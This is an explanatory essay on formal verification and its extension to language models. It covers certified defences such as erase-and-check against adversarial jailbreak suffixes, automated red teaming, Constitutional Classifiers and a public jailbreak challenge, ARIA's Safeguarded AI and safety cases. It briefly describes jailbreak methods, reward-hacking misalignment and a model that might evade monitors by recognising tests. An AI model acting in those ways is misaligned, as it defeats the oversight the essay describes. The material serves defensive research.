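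Researchers from the Reluplex line of work have gone on to work on transformers. Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, co-wrote *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

### What is a small change to a sentence?

Changing every pixel of a photograph by one brightness level doesn't change its meaning, but text has no equivalent change. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase may keep the meaning and change every word. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) identifies this as a basic obstacle to verifying language systems, along with the errors that build up across attention layers.

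DeepMind's verification team made an early attempt to get around it in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Po-Sen Huang, Robert Stanforth and colleagues, 2019). The paper defined a small change as replacing a limited number of words with listed synonyms, or of characters with likely typing errors. The number of combinations grows quickly. If a review has ten words with three synonyms each, there are 30 ways to swap a single word, but 3,676 ways to swap at most three.

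The team used this to avoid checking every combination. They represented the text as a list of numbers, so that each single swap moved it a certain distance in a certain direction. They then built a simplex, a many-dimensional version of a triangle, large enough to contain every permitted combination of swaps. This let them pass intervals through the network and train it to keep them narrow, as they had done with images. The trained networks lost little ordinary accuracy, and the team could verify far more of the networks' answers.

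Robin Jia, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford published a similar method the same year, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. On film reviews, a network trained with it was 75 per cent accurate under attack, against 8 per cent for an ordinarily trained one. Both teams worked with small classifiers that predated the large transformers. Their guarantees also depend on the list of synonyms, which is a limitation because words can be synonyms in one context but not another. For example, "cheap" and "inexpensive" are interchangeable when describing a hotel room but not a joke.

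VNN-COMP includes a newer benchmark called safeNLP, which covers two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and recognising medical queries where a bad answer could do harm. Its designers wrote many variants of each sentence, partly with a language model. A separate network turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The region to verify is the smallest box containing all these lists, and the classifier must give every point in it the same label.

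α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. A counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers, and possibly no sentence produces it. A proof has the opposite weakness, since a paraphrase that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. It also covers only the small classifier, not the much larger network that produced the numbers. And a chatbot might recognise the question about its identity correctly and still give a false answer.

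The Berkeley group had trouble formally specifying what a pedestrian is, and specifying what makes a language model's answer correct is harder still. "Take two tablets" may be good advice about one medicine and fatal about another, or safe for most people but dangerous for someone with liver disease. If a verifier used a learned judge as the specification, as Christiano had suggested, the proof would inherit all the judge's mistakes.

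### What certified defences certify

Some guarantees for language models avoid this problem by assuming that a judge is right about ordinary inputs and proving that an attacker cannot exploit a particular trick. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues (2023) did this for attacks that add a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request, chosen so that the model no longer refuses it.

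The defence, called erase-and-check, works as follows:

1. Pass the complete request to a filter that labels it harmful or safe.
2. Delete the last token and ask the filter again.
3. Repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
4. Reject the request if the filter labelled any version harmful.

If the attacker added at most 20 tokens to the end, one of these versions is the original request. The defence therefore rejects the attack whenever the filter would recognise the original as harmful. The two-line proof holds for a filter of any size, because it does not depend on the filter's inner workings. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method guaranteed detection for more than 90 per cent of the harmful requests in the team's tests.

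The guarantee covers only added suffixes of up to 20 tokens. It does not apply if an attacker instead rewrites the request as a scene in a novel. Kumar and colleagues also proved guarantees for tokens inserted elsewhere, but these require many more checks, and each check is another chance to reject a harmless request. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of texts, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19 per cent of harmless requests. In practice the figure is lower, because the checked versions of a request are similar and the filter's errors on them are correlated.

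Randomized smoothing can also handle large transformers, because it uses only their outputs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* points out that the method requires developers to retrain the classifier on noisy inputs. The guarantee again covers a region of numbers around a text, and that region does not translate simply into sentences.

### Proofs about parts of a model

Another approach is to work out how a model performs a task and use that knowledge to shorten the proof. This draws on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal components. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

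One study trained transformers with a single attention layer to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. But each additional number multiplies the number of runs by 64, so a list of ten would need more than 10¹⁸.

A shorter proof must rely on an explanation of why the model succeeds. In these models, attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and the model then copies the number with the most weight. If the proof can show that a 50 always outweighs a 40 by enough, it doesn't have to check every list that contains both. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy, but the drop was smaller when the explanation fitted the model more closely.

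The main obstacle was structureless noise. An explanation of how a model works never accounts for all of its weights, and a proof has to assume that the leftover parts combine in the worst possible way, though in practice they mostly cancel out. The resulting errors build up even within one layer, which suggests the problem would be worse in models with dozens of layers.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to check the explanations themselves. Interpretability researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a certain behaviour. They usually test it on a sample of inputs, with the rest of the network held at fixed values. Hadad and colleagues place the circuit next to the full network, give both the same input, and ask a verifier to prove that

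|circuit's output − network's output| ≤ δ

for every input in a region. Circuits found by sampling could fail this test after extremely small changes to the input.

Hadad and colleagues also show that it is easy to mistake a circuit for the smallest possible one. In one example, a network combines several signals and outputs the value of *x*₂. A circuit made of *x*₂, *x*₁ and a second copy of *x*₁ gives the right answer because the two copies cancel. It looks minimal because removing any single part breaks it, but removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves *x*₂, which works by itself. Repeatedly checking each part on its own can take up to a million proofs for a network with 1,000 components, and would still miss this. They ran their experiments on standard image networks from the verification literature.

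*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer to language models, but does so by changing the model. At the scale of GPT-2, it replaces one mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program, then adjusts the rest of the model under a constraint that keeps it from bypassing the program. A solver can then prove that the resulting three-connection circuit behaves correctly on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts and under small changes to its internal values. The paper states that this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2". The approach is closer to Berkeley's idea of correct-by-construction design than to a check of a finished model, and it covers only one small component.

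### The search for failures became red teaming

The directed search for failures was the part of the agenda that transferred most easily, because it needs only a system to run and a way to recognise a bad result. For language models, this search is called red teaming. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind automated it in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of offensive answers.

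The loop closely resembles VerifAI's, but the question-writing model replaces the sampler and the classifier replaces the temporal-logic monitor. The second change matters more, because a formula for the distance between two cars scores every run correctly if the measurements are correct, while a classifier may miss offensive answers or flag harmless ones. People therefore have to check the classifier's results.

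Christiano's ideas inspired Redwood Research's 2022 experiment on stories with injuries, which measured how much training on such failures helps. On ordinary story prompts, the filter reduced the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4 per cent to 0.003 per cent. Training the filter on the failures that people found made it harder to fool, but people could still find new ones. They needed 26 minutes with a software tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20.

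Developers now combine such filters with much larger searches for attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested filters that check a model's inputs and outputs and block help with dangerous tasks such as making chemical weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. Anthropic then invited the public to attack an updated version for a week in February 2025. Four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

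The first result was evidence that the filters were hard to beat, but the second shows why it was not a guarantee. *Beyond Red-Teaming* calls the safety claims for this class of filters "fundamentally heuristic" and proposes a formal analysis of the classifiers instead. Such an analysis could rule out failures in a region around known harmful requests, but people would still have to decide which requests belong in that region.

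### Where proofs still serve

Proofs remain most useful for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, where engineers can write the requirement down. Aviation has many such networks. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed three to VNN-COMP that estimate how long a part will last. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. Small sensor errors should not change the estimate much, a steady shift in the readings should move it in the expected direction, and readings within certain ranges should give estimates within a certain range. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 checks of these requirements, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

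Collins says it does this work because aviation authorities will have to approve such networks before anyone can use them in safety-critical functions. In 2023, Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

Another set of problems concerns a taxiing aircraft, the task that Boeing's TaxiNet performs. A camera image has too many pixels to verify directly, so the designers joined the controller to a second network that generates the image. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 checks, proving 59. This implements the Berkeley proposal to search over features of a scene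 instead of pixels. The proofs cover only images that the second network can generate.

Control engineers use verifiers in a similar way. One benchmark tests whether a learned controller keeps a small drone stable, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 checks, 68 of them with proofs. The benchmark represents the drone's physics with a small neural network, so an engineer who wants a guarantee about a real drone must also show that this network is accurate enough.

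None of this removes the gap between real numbers and computer arithmetic. In 2026 the organisers of VNN-COMP tightened their rules because a counterexample that was valid only within a rounding tolerance could contradict a correct proof. They now run every counterexample through one fixed version of the software, but acknowledge that borderline cases may give different results on another machine.

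Language models have begun to write verifiers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built a tool called Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems in the main track with no penalties, while the winner had one penalty. The lack of penalties does not prove that the tool's code is correct. The organisers eventually want to require every verifier to produce a proof with its answer, so that a separate program could check the result and no one would have to trust the verifier or its author.

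## What became of the people and the ideas?

Several of DeepMind's verification researchers went on to work on language models, but first they made one more large advance on ordinary networks. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) found a way to use tight but computationally demanding semidefinite relaxations on larger networks. They tested it on a digit classifier and a photograph classifier, neither of which had been trained to be verifiable. The method proved robustness for 88 per cent of the digit test images and 40 per cent of the photographs, compared with 1 and 6 per cent for earlier methods.

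The latest known use of the name "Robust and Verified AI team" is in the abstract of Dvijotham's 2021 talk at Los Alamos. It is unclear whether DeepMind closed the team, renamed it or merged it into another.

### DeepMind's verifiers after 2020

Po-Sen Huang, Sven Gowal and Kohli co-wrote *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) with many others. AlphaCode generated a huge number of candidate programs for each competition problem and discarded the 99 per cent or so that failed the example tests. A program that passed these tests could still be wrong.

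Huang, Dathathri and Jonathan Uesato also worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022. Its designers wrote 23 rules in plain English, such as a rule against claiming to be human, and asked people to judge separately whether Sparrow followed each one. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Kohli had wondered in 2019 whether natural language could serve as a specification language. Sparrow's designers used it as one, but relied on human judgement and models trained to predict that judgement instead of a verifier.

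Much of the old team worked together again on watermarking. Dathathri was the first author of a 2024 paper in *Nature* on SynthID-Text, which marks text written by a language model, and Huang, Gowal, Kohli and Robert Stanforth were among his co-authors. In a simplified version, a secret key gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. The model draws two candidates from its usual probabilities and outputs the one with the higher score. If the candidates' scores are independent, the chosen token scores 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time in ordinary text. Among 200 tokens, marked text would therefore average about 150 ones and ordinary text 100, and the count for ordinary text is rarely more than 14 away from that average. The mark is weak when the next word is predictable, because both candidates are then usually the same. Gowal led a 2025 paper on the version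 for images, which Google had by then applied to more than ten billion images and video frames.

Dvijotham was first author of a 2023 paper in *Nature Medicine* on CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to leave the decision to a doctor. Uesato moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), about models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways.

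Kohli stayed in charge of science at DeepMind. He co-authored the 2021 paper on AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and the 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an automatic evaluator scores each version. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Its loop is related to the learner and oracle that Jha and Seshia had analysed, and it works best on problems for which somebody can write an evaluator.

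### Berkeley keeps the agenda

Seshia's goals changed much less. In *Towards Verified AI-Based Autonomy*, he still defines verified AI by "strong, ideally provable" assurances and relies on Scenic and VerifAI. He now stresses modelling the environment throughout a machine's design, and wants formal methods to become routine design software, as they did for chips.

Researchers have begun using language models to assist with this work. *ScenicNL* (2024), from Seshia's group, uses them to turn written crash reports into Scenic programs. A report may say that a car was "moving slowly" without giving a speed, and a Scenic program can represent this as a range of speeds. In *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs* (2024), Seshia and colleagues had a language model translate programs into other programming languages and supply the facts a prover needs to confirm that the translation does the same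 thing as the original. Nobody has to write a specification, because the original program serves as one.

Dorsa Sadigh became a professor at Stanford, where she works on how robots can learn from people and interact with them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Seshia joined a more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its authors included Stuart Russell, Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, Jeannette Wing, who had taken part in the Pittsburgh workshop in 2016, and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The first author was David Dalrymple, a software engineer and mathematician known as davidad. The proposal has the same parts as the 2016 Berkeley paper, with a wider scope:

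| Berkeley, 2016 | Guaranteed safe AI, 2024 | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| System, *S* | An AI system | It may be highly autonomous and able to do many kinds of task |
| Environment, *E* | World model | It describes how the AI affects the outside world, including uncertainty about the model itself |
| Specification, Φ | Safety specification | It defines which effects on the world are acceptable |
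| Verifier, which answers yes or no | Verifier, which supplies a certificate | Other people can check the certificate, and the guarantee may be a limit on a probability |

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, describes one form of specification that caps the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Suppose a power grid has a 2 in 10,000 chance of a blackout on a given day if nobody intervenes, and the specification allows an AI's plan to add at most 1 in 10,000. The verifier then has to prove that the chance under the plan is at most 3 in 10,000. If engineers know some failure rates only as ranges, the proof has to hold for the worst rates in those ranges.

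Certificates make such proofs easier to share. Suppose a controller must keep a grid's frequency within 0.5 hertz of its target. Every second it removes a fifth of the current deviation, while disturbances add at most 0.1 hertz. If the deviation is at most 0.5 now, then one second later it is at most

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5.

The same argument applies to every later second, so one line of arithmetic covers an unlimited running time. The range from −0.5 to 0.5 is the certificate. Finding a certificate for a neural controller with many variables can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. Ammann wants AI to search for certificates and a small trusted program to check them.

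### ARIA's change of plan

The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was the first to run it and is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 proposal, succeeded him. ARIA's chief executive is Kathleen Fisher, who spoke alongside Wing in Pittsburgh and led HACMS, DARPA's programme on verified military software.

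The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI's output through if it comes with a valid proof.

In late 2025 ARIA dropped a large part of this programme. It had earmarked £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a team that would train AI systems to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA stopped it and moved the money to the tools.

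The political half of the plan also failed. ARIA says rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. The precedent is HACMS, whose verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter.

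The 2024 proposal was to prove guarantees about what an AI does, but much of ARIA's current work is on proving guarantees about software that an AI might attack. This aim is more modest and much more feasible, since engineers have verified such software before.

By autumn 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed rolling funding for teams that build and verify security-critical components. In an earlier call, ARIA had also sought teams to attack such components. Several theory projects had closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on mathematical guarantees for learning agents, while an Oxford project on certifying AI agents was still active. Outside security, one team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it operates. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

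### Three objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. He works at Anthropic, but gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* in a personal capacity. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several safety methods, but he says people claim too much for it and disputes three of their arguments.

He first rejects proving things about a large model's weights. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than existing tools can usefully verify, and a proof that treats those parameters as real numbers does not apply to the computer arithmetic that runs the model. The results of the verification competition support his point about size. But the objection is weaker against a plan to verify what the model produces, because a prover can check a 500-line program without analyzing the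 trillion-parameter model that wrote it.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that somebody would still have to show that the world model matches a world that people only partly understand. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It would be more realistic for a machine to prove that it never prints a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, but this would not stop anyone who had designed a new dangerous sequence.

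The best reply is that people and machines can look for errors in a written model. Ammann wants tools that show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare what happens with what the model allows. In the grid example, the proof assumes disturbances of at most 0.1 hertz. If a monitor measures 0.15 hertz while the deviation is 0.1, the deviation can grow to at most 0.23 in that second, so a backup controller still has time to take over. At a deviation of 0.5, the same disturbance could break the limit at once. The monitor also cannot help with anything its sensors miss. I therefore expect the reply to work for firewalls and perhaps grids, but hardly at all for biology.

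Finally, Hatfield-Dodds considers using AI to write verified tools instead of building generally capable AI. He is "broadly a fan" of the tools, but doesn't see them as an alternative to generally capable AI. He argues that explicit software will not match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems and have to deal with their risks. It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and having a robot carry out the answer.

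ARIA largely accepts this last point in its new plan, which no longer depends on other developers giving up general AI. Ammann also lists as an open question how far alignment methods will keep working as AI improves, because how much AI agents can help her programme depends on it.

### When proofs become cheap

The part of the third idea that Hatfield-Dodds liked is now much closer to being achieved. The seL4 team needed 20 person-years to verify 8,700 lines of code, or about two lines per person per working day. A language model can now attempt many such proofs, and failed attempts waste only computing time. The model does not have to be trustworthy, because a proof checker rejects every proof with a gap in it.

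Ehrenborg, in *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, reports results on 12,504 tasks in three programming languages. Each task gives a language model a formal specification and asks for a program with a proof that it meets the specification:

| Language | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model usually has to write more of the steps itself. The tasks also differ, so the table is not a fair comparison of the languages. The success rate on an easier kind of task, proving existing Dafny programs, rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

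Production code is harder. Ehrenborg also describes a benchmark based on a widely used cryptography library, where an expert may need days to verify one function. In preliminary tests, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs. All these figures date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the figures are best read as a lower limit on what AI can do now.

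Researchers have moved into checking code written by AI, where they see an opportunity. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had used mechanistic interpretability to shorten proofs about small transformers, founded Theorem, a company that does this work. The need for it is growing because AI can write code faster than anyone can review it by reading. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

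Cheap proofs do not make the specification any easier to choose. Consider a function that compares a password with the correct one. The natural specification is

the answer is yes ⇔ the two passwords are identical.

A program that compares the guess with the password letter by letter, and stops at the first difference, meets this specification. But it takes slightly longer when the first letter is right, so an attacker who can time it precisely can find the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of 26⁸, or about 209 billion. The password is therefore unsafe even though the proof is valid. To rule out the attack, someone has to think of adding to the specification that the running time must not depend on the password.

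Language models can propose specifications too, but somebody has to check them. On VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini produced correct code for 61.4 per cent, a sound and complete specification for 51 per cent and a successful proof for only 3.6 per cent. As proof gets easier, a wrong specification becomes more dangerous, because a capable model will find a program that satisfies it, much as a computer could satisfy the students' sorting rule by returning an empty list. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train models on proof tasks, since a proof covers every case and is harder to cheat than a set of tests. That is true only if the model does not also choose what it has to prove.

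Some specifications are easy to devise. Cryptographic functions already have mathematical definitions, and some requirements, such as never opening a file outside a permitted folder, apply to almost any program. *Proof-Carrying Code Completions* describes a prototype that automatically generates the conditions for dangerous operations and makes the language model prove them, so the user writes no logic. For everything else, Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. She also wants the people affected by a system to have ways to deliberate about the risks it may take, because a prover can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

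### Safety cases

The leading laboratories increasingly use safety cases instead to argue that their own models are safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives partly serve the purpose of Φ, and the scope partly serves that of *E*. Unlike formal verification, a safety case can use whatever evidence suits the system, including tests, expert judgement and, where one exists, a proof. For current models, the paper suggests arguing that a system is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, which a developer can support with evaluations, without defining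 good behaviour. But this argument no longer holds once the model improves, whereas a proof about a firewall holds however clever the attacker is, as long as its assumptions are true.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could easily match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

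Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection. The company confines models to isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely when staff start using them, and adds protection against misuse after release. Several imperfect layers can be much safer than one, but only if they do not fail together. The same condition applied to Mobileye's two sensor systems. A model that recognises when people are testing it might, for that reason, both pass the alignment tests and evade the monitors.

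Formal verification could strengthen one of these layers, the isolated environment. This is conventional software, and it is far easier to specify that a program inside it cannot reach the internet than to specify good behaviour. Such proofs would still depend on the hardware and on engineers connecting the machines correctly.

A safety case is also harder for outsiders to check than a proof. If a company leaves some of its evidence out of the public version, readers cannot tell whether the missing part would weaken the argument. They could check a proof certificate themselves without trusting the company, but nobody knows how to write one for the claim that a model's misalignment poses little risk.
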